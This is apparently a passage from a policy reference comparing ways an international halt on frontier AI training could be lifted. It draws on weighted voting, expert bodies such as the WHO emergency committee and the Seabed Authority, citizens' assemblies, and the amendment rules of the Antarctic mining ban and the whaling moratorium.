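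Ending a halt differs from punishing a violation, and a government might give up its veto over one but not the other. But China today would have a similar reason to distrust the arrangement, since a halt would begin while the United States was ahead. If votes were weighted by compute, the leading state would also have the most say over when its rivals could start catching up.

### Weighted votes in plans for AI

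The most detailed AI proposal with weighted votes is William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would build AGI rather than halt its development, but its members would stop frontier training elsewhere, and training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would need the organisation's approval. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

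Votes would be based on investment. The United States would get 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and, according to the plan's summary, two thirds of the founding members.

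The draft treaty text at the end of the note leaves out that second requirement. Companies can buy equity but can't vote. If they bought the whole 23% and the organisation counted only equity with voting rights, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, and could also take major decisions alone. With the second requirement, it would also need five other founders to agree.

The 10²⁷ limit can also change over time, and changing it is not on the draft's list of major decisions. On a literal reading, the United States could therefore raise the limit with its own 52%. MacAskill would give Washington a majority because he thinks the likely alternative is American domination without any partners. That is a reasonable argument for joining the project, but a US majority gives the other members little protection against the limit being lifted early.

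In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis had already proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which also combined a worldwide moratorium with a single exempt project. Only the consortium could develop advanced AI, on behalf of the states that signed. Under either plan, the most important decision is how fast the exempt project may go, because it could build superintelligence while the moratorium on everyone else stayed in force.

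### Should compute bring more votes?

The best argument for weighting votes by compute is that a halt works only if the states with the chips comply. With one vote per state, a hundred governments could outvote the United States and China while holding less than a fifth of the world's compute. Such a rule may produce decisions that nobody can enforce, or keep the two leading powers from joining.

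But this argument applies mainly to states that want to resume, which may break the rules if they lose the vote. A state that wants the halt to continue has no rule to break if it loses, because lifting the halt permits training but doesn't require it. Concern about compliance therefore supports giving the states that hold the compute more power to end a halt, and their companies gain most from resuming. If resumption went badly, the harm would also reach countries that had almost no votes.

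Another possible argument is that countries with more compute know more about AI. Nitzan and Paroush's theorem does give better-informed voters more weight, but by much less than the difference in compute. For a voter who is right with probability p, the best weight is proportional to

ln[p/(1 − p)].

A voter who is right 90% of the time should therefore get about 2.6 times the weight of one who is right 70% of the time. In the earlier example, A has 14 times the weight of C. To deserve that much more weight than a voter who is right 70% of the time, a state would have to be right 99.9993% of the time. The American and Chinese governments may well have the best technical staff, but no government is that reliable.

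Weighting votes by compute would also reward states for buying chips before the count. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth in the world's AI compute at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of the compute in use is less than a year old. If a country with a 10% share bought twice as many new chips as planned for one year, while everyone else kept to the trend, its share would rise to 16%, enough to block any decision that needs 85% of the vote. The extra chips would also be available for training when the halt ended.

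### Dates, caps and a second majority

The simplest way to prevent a race for votes is to count the compute that states had on a date before the negotiations began, so that governments would gain no votes by buying more chips. But the weights would soon be out of date. If compute kept growing at the same rate, a count from the end of 2025 would cover less than a third of the compute in use a year later. During a long halt, a country might keep votes for chips it had scrapped years before.

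Drafters could schedule recounts of computing power, but any recount would give states a reason to buy chips in advance. Intelsat's negotiators faced a version of this problem, and the *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) treat the period over which to measure use and the time between adjustments as separate choices. An AI treaty could recount every five years but use each country's average over the whole period, which would make a last-minute purchase less valuable. Votes should adjust automatically, given how long the IMF's members have had to wait for the US Congress to approve changes to their voting shares.

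A cap on any one state's votes would limit American dominance, but its effect on China would depend on how the excess was divided. Suppose a treaty with 150 parties limited each state to 40% of the votes. The United States would lose 32 percentage points. If the other states shared these equally, as in Intelsat, China would have about 10.2% and the remaining 148 states nearly 50%. If they shared the points in proportion to their compute, China would have about 21%. With a threshold of 80%, the United States would have a veto either way, but China would have one only under the proportional method.

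Requiring a majority of states as well as a majority of weighted votes would protect countries with little compute. The EU's qualified majority counts both governments and population, which also makes it harder for large states to block decisions. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the EU's population but can't block a decision by themselves, because that takes at least four governments. Amendments to the IMF's founding treaty need the support of three fifths of the members, with 85% of the votes, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer at first required a two-thirds vote of its parties, and those in favor had to represent half of the total consumption of the restricted chemicals. The International Seabed Authority groups states into chambers by their interests.

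If lifting an AI halt required the support of states with two thirds of the compute and of two thirds of 150 states, the United States could meet the first condition by itself but would still need 99 other governments to meet the second. China would have one vote in 150 and practically no influence through its compute, so it would probably demand a veto as well. The second condition would also make the halt more likely to end late, since 51 states could prolong it because they feared resumption or wanted something in return for their votes.

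The parties could require two majorities, one weighted by computing power and one of states, only for raising the cap. Neither the holders of compute nor the other states could then end the halt alone. The two leading powers would probably let a majority of states lower the cap only if there were a limit on how far it could fall in one year.

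## Giving the decision to an expert body

Governments could instead leave some or all of the decision to experts. Experts can advise while states decide, make proposals that take effect unless states reject them, or decide alone. Governments have tried all three with other dangerous or disputed matters.

### Advisers report and the government decides

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which make a virus more dangerous or better at spreading. The pause covered work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, how to handle such research. In May 2016 the board reported that only a small share of the experiments raised serious concern, and that these should pass an extra review before receiving funding.

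The pause continued for about 19 months after the advisers reported. In January 2017 the White House set out what the extra review should contain and told departments that adopting such a review would be enough to resume funding. The health department issued its review framework on 19 December 2017, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lifted the pause the same day, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The pause had lasted just over three years.

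The government lifted the funding pause once it had a working review procedure, without requiring a finding that the research was safe. Feedstuffs' *NIH lifts funding pause* describes the procedure as involving the funding agency and a department-level group. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright was still not persuaded that the work would do more good than harm, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Some of the experts quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* welcomed the framework but thought it left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly. An AI halt could end the same way, with a licensing system replacing the cap before anyone had settled the argument about danger.

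The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them. Its director, Francis Collins, cited these exemptions to argue that the new policy was not a major change. The 2017 decision lasted until May 2025, when President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

When experts only advise, governments can also ignore them. The whaling scientists described later in this reference developed a procedure for setting catch limits, but governments have never used it.

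### A recommendation that stands unless states reject it

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters, gives its experts much more influence. A company that wants to explore or mine needs a sponsoring state and an approved plan of work. The plan goes to the Legal and Technical Commission. The Authority's Council elects the Commission's 41 members, who decide by simple majority if they can't reach consensus.

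Under the 1994 agreement adopted by the UN General Assembly, the Council must approve a plan that the Commission recommends unless two thirds of the members present and voting reject it. The two thirds must include a majority in each of the Council's four chambers, or voting groups. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally counts as approved after 60 days.

The Council has 36 members, and three of its chambers have only four each. One of these three consists of the states that have invested most in seabed mining. If two of those four states vote to approve a plan, the other two lack the majority needed to reject it, so the plan goes ahead even if the other 34 Council members all vote against it. When the Commission has not recommended the plan, approval needs a two-thirds vote of the Council, and three members of a four-member chamber can block it. A favourable recommendation therefore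 reduces the support needed from 24 states to two, if every member votes.

Thirty of the Commission's members attended its July 2026 session in person, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Legal and Technical Commission concludes second part of 31st session* (2026), so 16 experts, a majority of those attending, could make that recommendation.

The agreement also requires the Council to finish the mining rules within two years if asked to by a state whose national intends to apply for a mining plan. If the Council misses this deadline, it must still consider pending applications and provisionally approve them under whatever rules and principles exist. Nauru made such a request in 2021, and the Council missed the deadline in July 2023. A month earlier, Pew Charitable Trusts (2023) urged the Council to instruct the Commission not to recommend any mining plan while there were no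 rules. That was the sensible place to intervene because, given the voting rule, it might have been too late once the Commission had recommended a plan.

The rules were still unfinished in July 2026, and nobody had mined the international seabed commercially. By then 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). That month the Commission recommended extending three exploration contracts. The Council extended one held by a subsidiary of The Metals Company, although the company was seeking permits for the same areas from a US agency, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

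A similar rule for an AI halt could be dangerous. If the four states with the most chips formed a chamber, the United States and China could together get any recommendation to raise the cap approved. On one reading, the technical body in Scher and colleagues' draft could also make changes that stand unless the council stops them. Negotiators who like the seabed rule could use it only for recommendations to lower the cap, so that silence or a split among states would leave the stricter limit in place.

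### An official who decides after hearing experts

The World Health Organization comes closest to letting experts decide. Its director-general can declare or end a public health emergency of international concern without a vote of the member states. The director-general must first convene an emergency committee of outside experts and consider its advice, along with the scientific evidence and information from the affected country.

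The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020. Three years later, the committee thought the pandemic was probably at a transition point but advised keeping the emergency in force, and Tedros followed that advice, according to WHO's *Statement on the fourteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2023). The committee met again on 4 May 2023. Lawyers explained its mandate, members declared any conflicts of interest, and WHO staff presented the evidence on deaths, immunity and vaccination.

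According to WHO (2023), the committee then considered three criteria: whether COVID-19 was still an extraordinary event, whether it posed a risk to other states through international spread, and whether it might require a coordinated response. It also discussed the advantages and drawbacks of keeping the emergency in place. Members had asked in advance what would happen to vaccines with emergency listings, and staff told them that access should continue. The committee advised moving to long-term management, and Tedros agreed and ended the emergency. WHO still rated the global risk as high, and countries were reporting much less data than before.

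The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) can overrule its emergency committee. In July 2022 the committee's members split nine to six against declaring mpox an emergency, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. So the final decision belongs to an official whom member states elect for a five-year term.

WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the director-general renews them, which forces a regular review, but the emergency itself has no expiry date. This arrangement seems worth copying for an AI halt, which could have a fixed timetable for expert reviews and still continue if a review were late or inconclusive.

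But governments gave up much less to WHO than they would by letting experts end an AI halt. The recommendations WHO issues with an emergency declaration are not binding. The United States ended its own COVID-19 emergency on 11 May 2023, a date it had announced months earlier. If the director-general is wrong to end an emergency, states can keep their own precautions and WHO can declare another. A country that disagreed with a decision to lift an AI halt could stop its own companies, but that would not protect it from models trained elsewhere.

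### How much protection the states' vote adds

The voting model used earlier can roughly compare these arrangements. Suppose experts favour lifting the halt in 5% of unsafe cases and 95% of safe ones. A council of 15 states then considers their report. Each state is right 70% of the time and judges independently of the experts. If the experts oppose lifting the halt, it continues.

| Arrangement | Chance of lifting if resumption is unsafe | Chance of keeping the halt if resumption is safe |
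|---|---|---|
| Experts advise, and 8 of 15 states must approve | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| Experts propose, and 10 of 15 states must reject | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| Experts decide | 5% | 5% |

If a proposal stands unless states reject it, early lifting is more than five times as likely as when states must approve it, but late lifting is about half as likely. With even prior odds, requiring approval is better if early lifting is at least about four times as harmful as late lifting. Most people who want a halt would put the ratio far higher.

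The calculation depends on governments having their own evidence. If they know only what the experts tell them, a vote adds governments' interests to the decision but hardly any information.

### What question to ask

Finke considers a council of AI safety experts that would meet regularly and whose approval would be necessary to relax the limits. The parties could ask it for an overall forecast, such as the probability that unrestricted AI development would cause human extinction within 25 years. They would then compare this with the probability if the agreement continued. (As worded, Finke's test would end the agreement if keeping it made extinction substantially less likely. The intended test is presumably the reverse.)

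Finke gives two reasons why states might distrust such a forecast. They may disagree with the council about which risks matter, since one government may care most about mass unemployment and another about AI that escapes human control. The states as a group may also be more or less cautious than the council. In either case, they would see the council as a limit on their sovereignty and be less likely to join the agreement.

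The forecast itself would also be a problem, because experts judging an AI halt would have to predict the behaviour of models that nobody had yet trained, whereas the WHO committee could look at deaths and immunity levels. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts of human extinction.

Finke's alternative is to give the council narrower questions that the parties consider central to safety, like a list of unsolved problems in mathematics. The council might judge whether developers could prove that an AI system meets a safety requirement, or whether researchers could explain a model's outputs through a complete set of concepts that people understand. It might also judge whether a model resists misuse when well-paid testers try to make it produce harmful output.

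Narrow questions are easier to answer but can miss the danger. Finke describes a misuse test in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A council could have certified the first result correctly and still misled the governments relying on it. Finke doesn't recommend a particular test, and warns that none of these tests would be sufficient alone.

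### Choosing the experts and keeping them independent

If governments appoint experts who then vote as their governments wish, the expert body becomes another council of states. Long, staggered terms would make this less likely. With five-year terms and a fifth of the seats changing each year, a coalition of governments would need three years to replace a majority. A ban on immediate reappointment would remove one way for governments to reward loyal members.

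An AI expert body should also not depend on fees from licensed training runs, because an authority that expects to be funded by fees from an activity has a reason to permit it. The International Seabed Authority is in this position. Member states fund it for now, but under the 1994 agreement their contributions continue only until it has enough income from other sources, which can include payments from mining contractors. Depending on a few governments is also risky. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth after the United States announced that it would leave. If the parties paid into a fund at the start to cover perhaps ten years, governments would find it harder to threaten the body by withholding money.

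National balance can conflict with expertise. The largest companies and many of the best-informed researchers are in the United States and China, but other countries would see a body drawn mainly from those two as representing the countries that gain most from resuming. Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts about the risks and the most promising safety methods, but expects contradictory answers and no clear majority at present. If the two groups agreed, other countries might find that more persuasive than agreement within either group.

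The body should also publish its disagreements. An 8–7 vote for "safe" is far weaker evidence than a unanimous one, but a report that the experts "found resumption safe" could describe either. Publishing names might expose members to pressure at home, so it may be better to publish the vote count and the dissenters' reasons without naming them.

Secret evidence is the hardest of these problems. Experts may need to see unreleased models, training methods and intelligence about covert projects, but neither American nor Chinese officials will want the other country's experts to examine all of this. A small group from countries that both governments trust could inspect the material and tell the full body whether the public summary is fair. The full body would then have to rely on a few people's word, which might matter most when the evidence concerns a covert project.

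### The UN panel on AI

The UN already has an expert body on AI, but it could not end a halt. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may have the same nationality, so the United States and China can hold at most four seats between them.

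The panel may review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, publish an annual report and shorter briefs, and update the General Assembly. Its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and its remit excludes military AI. It cannot inspect laboratories or demand data from companies, and its conclusions are not binding. It could summarise the published evidence on whether AI had become safer, but states would have to give it a new mandate before it could certify that the conditions for lifting a halt had been met. American opposition to the panel, even with its current limited powers, suggests that this would be difficult.

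### Who should choose how much risk to accept

Even perfectly informed experts couldn't determine from their knowledge alone whether a halt should end. Suppose they agreed that resuming AI development had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a good chance of curing several major diseases. Someone would still have to decide whether that was acceptable, and expertise in machine learning gives nobody a special right to decide that for everyone else.

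DemocracyNext's *AI governance* makes this argument about AI policy in general, describing the questions as political and social as well as technical. Austin's *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) objects that a handful of executives and officials now decide which risks to take, without political accountability. Austin cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place. The American government has rejected a pause, so a vote by governments may not reflect public opinion any better than a vote by experts.

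*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay by the Yale political scientist Landemore with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and governments. The argument starts from the stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Landemore thinks that companies and countries would prefer a shared slowdown to a dangerous lead, but race because they don't trust one another.

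Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and holding back while the other races is worth nothing. A country should then hold back if it thinks the other is at least 60% likely to do the same, so better assurance can stop the race. If the shared slowdown were worth only 5, each country would race even if it were certain the other would hold back, and an assembly could change that only by changing what governments want.

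Landemore argues that assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, but evaluators who are appointed by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. This is a strong argument against letting company-appointed experts certify the end of a halt. But the witness may not have to be an assembly of citizens. Inspectors from neutral countries might serve equally well, and they would understand more of what they saw. The main advantage of an assembly is that it could speak for the people who would bear the risk.

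Landemore's earlier essay in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* explains in more detail how global deliberation could work. AI models would first consult huge numbers of people online and draft a statement within months. Participants would then deliberate online. Finally, local and national assemblies would lead to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. Landemore concedes that the people consulted might be unrepresentative and that AI models can distort the range of human values. The result would not be legally binding, but Landemore hopes it would gain weight over time, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

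A citizens' assembly would have the months it needs to learn and deliberate, because lifting a halt is seldom urgent and the halt would remain in force while the assembly met. That pace would be far too slow for an emergency. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a global assembly then being set up, with climate as its first subject.

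A small assembly might not reflect a narrow majority. Suppose 55% of the world's people would support lifting the halt after hearing the evidence. A random assembly of 100 would have an 18% chance of producing no majority in favour, compared with less than 0.1% for an assembly of 1,000. But a larger assembly is more expensive and must hold most of its discussions in small groups.

A citizens' assembly chosen by lottery would be hard to keep independent of governments. Even if the lottery were fair, a state that controls its media and can punish its citizens could influence the members who live there. If seats were allocated by population, an assembly of 100 would have about four Americans, and it is hard to imagine the US or Chinese government treating its vote as final. An assembly seems more useful for advising on the acceptable level of risk, before anyone knows which companies or countries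 a particular decision would favour.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post, proposes a similar role. It argues that assemblies should set out values and acceptable risk in advance and later review whether institutions acted properly. It would leave technical diagnosis to specialists, partly because diagnosis can require speed and partly because sharing the details might be dangerous.

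### Experts estimate the danger, states set the limit

The decision can be divided along the same line. Experts would estimate the probability that resumption is unsafe, and states, perhaps advised by an assembly, would decide how large a probability they could accept. If early lifting is R times as harmful as late lifting, the halt should end only when the probability of danger is at most

1/(R + 1).

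Suppose the experts put the risk at 3%. A state that sets R at 20 can accept a risk of up to 4.8% and should vote to resume, while a state that sets R at 100 can accept only about 1% and should vote to wait. The two states can agree on every fact and still disagree about the vote, and everyone can see that the disagreement comes from their different values of R.

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments. To accept a hypothesis, they must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, since they can report probabilities and let others act on them. This is a good reason to ask an expert body for probabilities instead of a certificate of safety.

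It doesn't remove every judgement about values, however. Suppose eight of 15 experts put the danger at 0.1% and the other seven put it at 20%. The median estimate, 0.1%, would justify resuming at R = 100, but the average, 9.4%, would not. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the average is the better guide because it accounts for the chance that the worried minority is correct. The treaty should specify how to combine the estimates before they arrive, or governments will argue for whichever method gives the answer they want.

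Under Finke's plan, states agree on the conditions for ending the halt before anyone judges whether they are met. This makes it harder for a state to raise the standard at the last moment, but it also commits everyone to tests that may be outdated by the time they are applied. States could keep a final vote in case that happens. If the organisation found the conditions met, the parties would have 90 days to approve lifting the halt, and any state voting against would have to publish the evidence or the risk that the conditions had missed.

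## How the Antarctic mining ban can be lifted

States decide whether to lift the ban on mining in Antarctica, under rules designed to make lifting it hard. The ban is in Article 7 of the *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, known as the Madrid Protocol: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." Article 25 contains the rules for changing it.

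Most of the power belongs to the consultative parties, the states that can vote at meetings under the 1959 Antarctic Treaty. A state qualifies mainly by doing substantial research in Antarctica, but any consultative party can block a newcomer, according to Opinio Juris' *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (2026). There were 26 consultative parties in 1991 and 29 by 2023, after Bulgaria, Ukraine and the Czech Republic gained the status. By then 42 states had joined the Protocol, including some that could not vote at the meetings.

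### Counting the votes

The Protocol entered into force on 14 January 1998. For the first 50 years, states can change the ban only through the Antarctic Treaty's ordinary amendment procedure. Every consultative party must agree to the change and then ratify it, so any one of the 29 can block it at either stage.

From January 2048, any consultative party can also demand a conference to review the Protocol. Under *Article 25*, the conference can adopt a change by a majority of all the parties, provided that majority includes three quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. The change enters into force once three quarters of the current consultative parties have ratified it, including all 26 of the 1991 group.

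The table uses the 2023 membership.

| Step | States needed | Fewest that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment, at any time | All 29 consultative parties | 1 of the 29 |
| Adoption at a review conference, from 2048 | 22 of 42 parties, including 20 of the 1991 group | 7 of the 1991 group |
| Entry into force of a change adopted there | All 26 of the 1991 group | 1 of the 26 |

The three-quarters rule for ratification currently has no effect, because it requires only 22 of the 29 consultative parties to ratify, and all 26 of the 1991 group must ratify anyway. It would require more than those 26 ratifications only if there were at least 35 consultative parties.

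Under the review procedure available from 2048, Bulgaria, Ukraine and the Czech Republic lose their vetoes, but each of the other 26 states can still block a change by refusing to ratify it. If each of the 26 has a 95% chance of supporting a change, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least the 20 votes needed for adoption is above 99.9%, but the chance that all 26 ratify is only 26%.

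### The ban does not expire in 2048

The ban has no end date, though many people believe it ends in 2048. The mistake dates back to the signing of the Protocol, when the Los Angeles Times' *31 Nations Sign Pact to Protect Antarctica* (1991) described a ban "for the next 50 years". The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* attributes this common misconception to the review clause. The ban continues after 2048 if no consultative party asks for a conference, or if a conference meets and fails to agree.

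The consultative parties adopted a resolution in 2016 noting that the Protocol has no expiry date (Australian Antarctic Program, *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*, 2016). All of them supported reaffirming the ban again in 2023, a US embassy official told Daily Maverick (2024). The newspaper had earlier complained, in *Antarctica's mining ban may face meltdown, but let's pretend everything's chill*, that such reassurances play down the ways out in the Protocol. This criticism is fair because one state may be able to leave the ban even if the 26 never agree to lift it.

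### A mining regime has to come first

Even with twenty-six ratifications, the ban continues unless a binding legal regime for Antarctic mining is in force. That regime must include an agreed way to decide whether any mining is acceptable and, if so, under what conditions. Any proposal to change the ban at a review conference must include such a regime.

The regime must also protect the interests of states on all sides of the territorial dispute. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlap. *Governance Structures*, from the National Academies Press, explains that the United States and Russia recognise none of the seven claims and reserve the right to make their own. The 1959 treaty left these disputes unsettled, which is easier while nobody has to decide who can license a mine or collect royalties from it.

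Lifting the ban would therefore not authorise any mine, because a company would still need permission under the new regime and could be refused. But the condition only requires a procedure to exist, so even a lax one would count if all 26 states accepted it. The consultative parties could presumably also remove the condition by unanimous amendment.

### How one state could leave

Under Article 25, any party may give notice that it is leaving the Protocol if a change to the ban has not entered into force three years after its adoption. The withdrawal takes effect two years after the notice. If a conference adopted a change in 2048 and too few states ratified it by 2051, a state could be out of the Protocol in 2053. It would still belong to the Antarctic Treaty, but the Protocol's ban would no longer bind it.

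This makes the 26 vetoes weaker than they appear. A government that refuses to ratify keeps the ban in force, but after three years its refusal also lets any other party leave. To keep the exit closed, opponents of mining have to prevent adoption, and that takes seven of the 1991 group. (The seven countries with territorial claims all belong to it, so they could do this together.)

Three years is a short time to collect 26 ratifications. The Protocol needed ratification by the same 26 states, and this took more than six years even though all of them had agreed to the text. Down To Earth's *A historic agreement to conserve Antarctica becomes a legally-binding treaty* reports that Japan ratified last. In 2005 the parties agreed an annex on liability for environmental emergencies, which had still not entered into force in 2023. Even if a proposal to lift the ban had as much support as the ban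 had in 1991, it could miss the deadline by three years.

Read literally, the text would even allow a state to vote for a change, withhold its own ratification for three years and then leave. The new mining regime would be part of the unratified change, so the departing state might face no agreed rules on mining. Other governments would object, and a company might hesitate to invest billions at a site claimed by Australia or Chile.

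A state might not wait until 2048. Daily Maverick (2025) describes an American exit as plausible now, starting with proposed changes at an annual meeting or a review conference. The Antarctic Treaty has its own exit clause that lets a party leave if certain changes to the treaty have not taken effect within two years. It is less clear whether leaving the treaty would also release a state from the Protocol.

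### Why the rules took this form

The consultative parties first tried to regulate mining. Companies became interested in Antarctica after the oil price shocks of the 1970s, and in 1982 governments began negotiating a minerals convention, which they finished in June 1988. Even under that convention, opening an area would have required the unanimous approval of 20 nations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Antarctica*.

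The convention could enter into force only if every state with a territorial claim joined, so any one of them could block it. Two of them, Australia and France, refused to join. In May 1989 Bob Hawke, Australia's prime minister, announced that Australia would not sign and would seek a mining ban instead. Michel Rocard, the French prime minister, made it a joint proposal that August. *Death of a Treaty*, a law article written at the time, describes how their opposition thwarted the convention. Both countries used their veto over rules permitting mining to push for a ban, which they obtained within about two years.

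The last dispute was over how to end the ban. In spring 1991, the chief American delegate, Curtis Bohlen, said that the draft ban would last at least 50 years but was "not a permanent ban" (*Antarctic Mining Ban Gains Ground*, The Christian Science Monitor). In June the United States refused to accept the draft, although the other 25 voting members were ready to sign (*U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica*, Los Angeles Times). A British minister told Parliament that the parties had failed to agree on the review article and that the United States wanted more time to consider the amendment procedure (Hansard, 1991).

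*U.S. targets last wilderness* (Sorensen, 1991), an article in a campaigning newspaper, reported that the draft would have given each country a veto over mining. The United States wanted any country to be able to leave on two years' notice. The final text is a compromise that keeps the vetoes of the 1991 group but lets a state leave only after a change has been adopted and then stalled. President Bush accepted it on 3 July, saying that it gave Antarctica effective protection "without foreclosing the options of future generations" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991).

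A committee of the US House of Representatives wrote in 1992 that the United States had made the exit clause a condition of signing. Negotiators of an AI halt should expect similar demands from the United States or China.

Some critics want to remove the option of lifting the ban before anyone can use it. Patrick Flamm and Alan Hemmings, in a paper for the German research institute GIGA (2022), propose turning the present ban into an explicit prohibition on extracting oil and gas. But amending the Protocol before 2048 requires unanimity, which protects the ban but also lets any consultative party that wants to keep the option of extraction block attempts to close the ban's loopholes, including this proposal.

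### What an AI halt could borrow

The requirement for a replacement regime seems the most useful part. Under Finke's plan, an AI halt could expire after five years with nothing in its place. A treaty could instead keep the halt in force until there is a working licensing system, with inspectors, a procedure for judging large training runs and the power to refuse them. Inspections would then continue after the cap ends. The treaty should also list the licensing body's minimum powers, since governments eager to resume might otherwise set up one without real power.

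The drawback is that a state can prolong the halt by blocking the licensing regime, without having to argue that resumption is dangerous. The Antarctic minerals convention took six years to negotiate and never entered into force. Negotiators of an AI halt could limit this problem by starting work on the licensing regime as soon as the halt began, and by letting a supermajority adopt it. If every state had to consent to the regime, a low voting threshold for lifting the halt would make little difference.

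It also makes sense to separate adoption from entry into force for the biggest decisions. A conference votes on the evidence available that week, whereas ratification gives legislatures time to review that evidence and perhaps see new test results. That delay would be valuable before ending the ban on developing superintelligence. Ratification would be too slow for adjusting a training cap, which may need to change every year.

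Unanimous ratification is harder to recommend. In the voting model used earlier, if 26 governments were each right 70% of the time, they would all agree that resumption was safe in only about one of every 10,000 cases where it was. A treaty could instead require two thirds of the parties to adopt a change and three quarters to ratify it. Fewer changes would then be adopted but never ratified, and states would have less reason to insist on an exit clause like the Antarctic one.

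The fixed list of 26 states stops the number of vetoes at the review stage from growing, whereas Scher and colleagues' council would gain a veto with each new member. But a similar list of important AI powers would go out of date much faster than a list of countries doing polar research. After ten years, some founders with hardly any chips might still hold a veto while a leading AI power had no veto.

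Negotiators should be wary of the mining ban's exemption for scientific research. Daily Maverick reports that Russia has been looking for oil and gas around Antarctica since the ban entered into force, and has described the work as research. An AI halt that exempted safety research could have the same problem. A laboratory might develop better training methods, call the work safety research, and be ready to use them on the day the halt ended.

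### A ban that has cost little to keep

The ban has lasted almost 29 years, and no government has formally proposed lifting it. This is weak evidence that equally strict rules would survive in an AI halt, because states gave up very little. Nobody was mining Antarctica in 1991, and geologists could only speculate about what was there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unlikely to Agree to Antarctic Mining Ban*. Even the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, the failed 1988 agreement, mentions only a "possibility" of exploitable minerals.

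Antarctica may hold a great deal of oil and metal. Sorensen quotes an oil company representative who in 1979 put the potential of the most promising areas at around 50 billion barrels, and Flamm and Hemmings write of massive untapped deposits. But the ice is about 1.6 kilometres thick, and companies could get oil and metals more cheaply elsewhere. The other states' monthly loss from delay (L in the earlier bargaining formula) has therefore been close to zero, and nobody has had much reason to buy a veto holder's consent or break the rule. An AI halt would stop companies that are already training frontier models, so pressure to lift or break it would begin on the first day.

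There was also no race to mine Antarctica. A country that opened a mine five years before its rivals might earn some money, but the rivals could see the ships and drilling equipment arrive and would still have other places to dig. But resuming frontier AI training five years early might give a country a lead that no one could close. The Antarctic exit clause gives the other parties at least two years' notice, which is ample time to respond to a mine. A state leaving an AI halt could spend those two years buying chips and preparing its first training run, and the other leading power would probably give notice as soon as the first state had.

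## The whaling moratorium and why it was never lifted

Unlike Antarctic mining, whaling was a working industry when states banned it, and several of them wanted to resume it. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which administers a 1946 whaling convention, voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling from 1986. Its members promised to review the ban by 1990, but it is still in force.

### A pause with a review date

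Each member of the Commission has one vote. A simple majority can pass a resolution, but changing the catch limits takes three quarters of the votes cast, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). The limits are in the Schedule, an annex to the convention. A member can exempt itself from a change by objecting, normally within 90 days.

At first the three-quarters rule protected the whalers. A UN conference called for a ten-year moratorium in 1972, when the Commission had 14 members. The next year the members voted eight to five in favor, but the proposal needed ten votes. Thirty-seven members attended the 1982 meeting, where a moratorium passed by 25 votes to seven with five abstentions. It would have failed if two of the abstaining states had voted against it.

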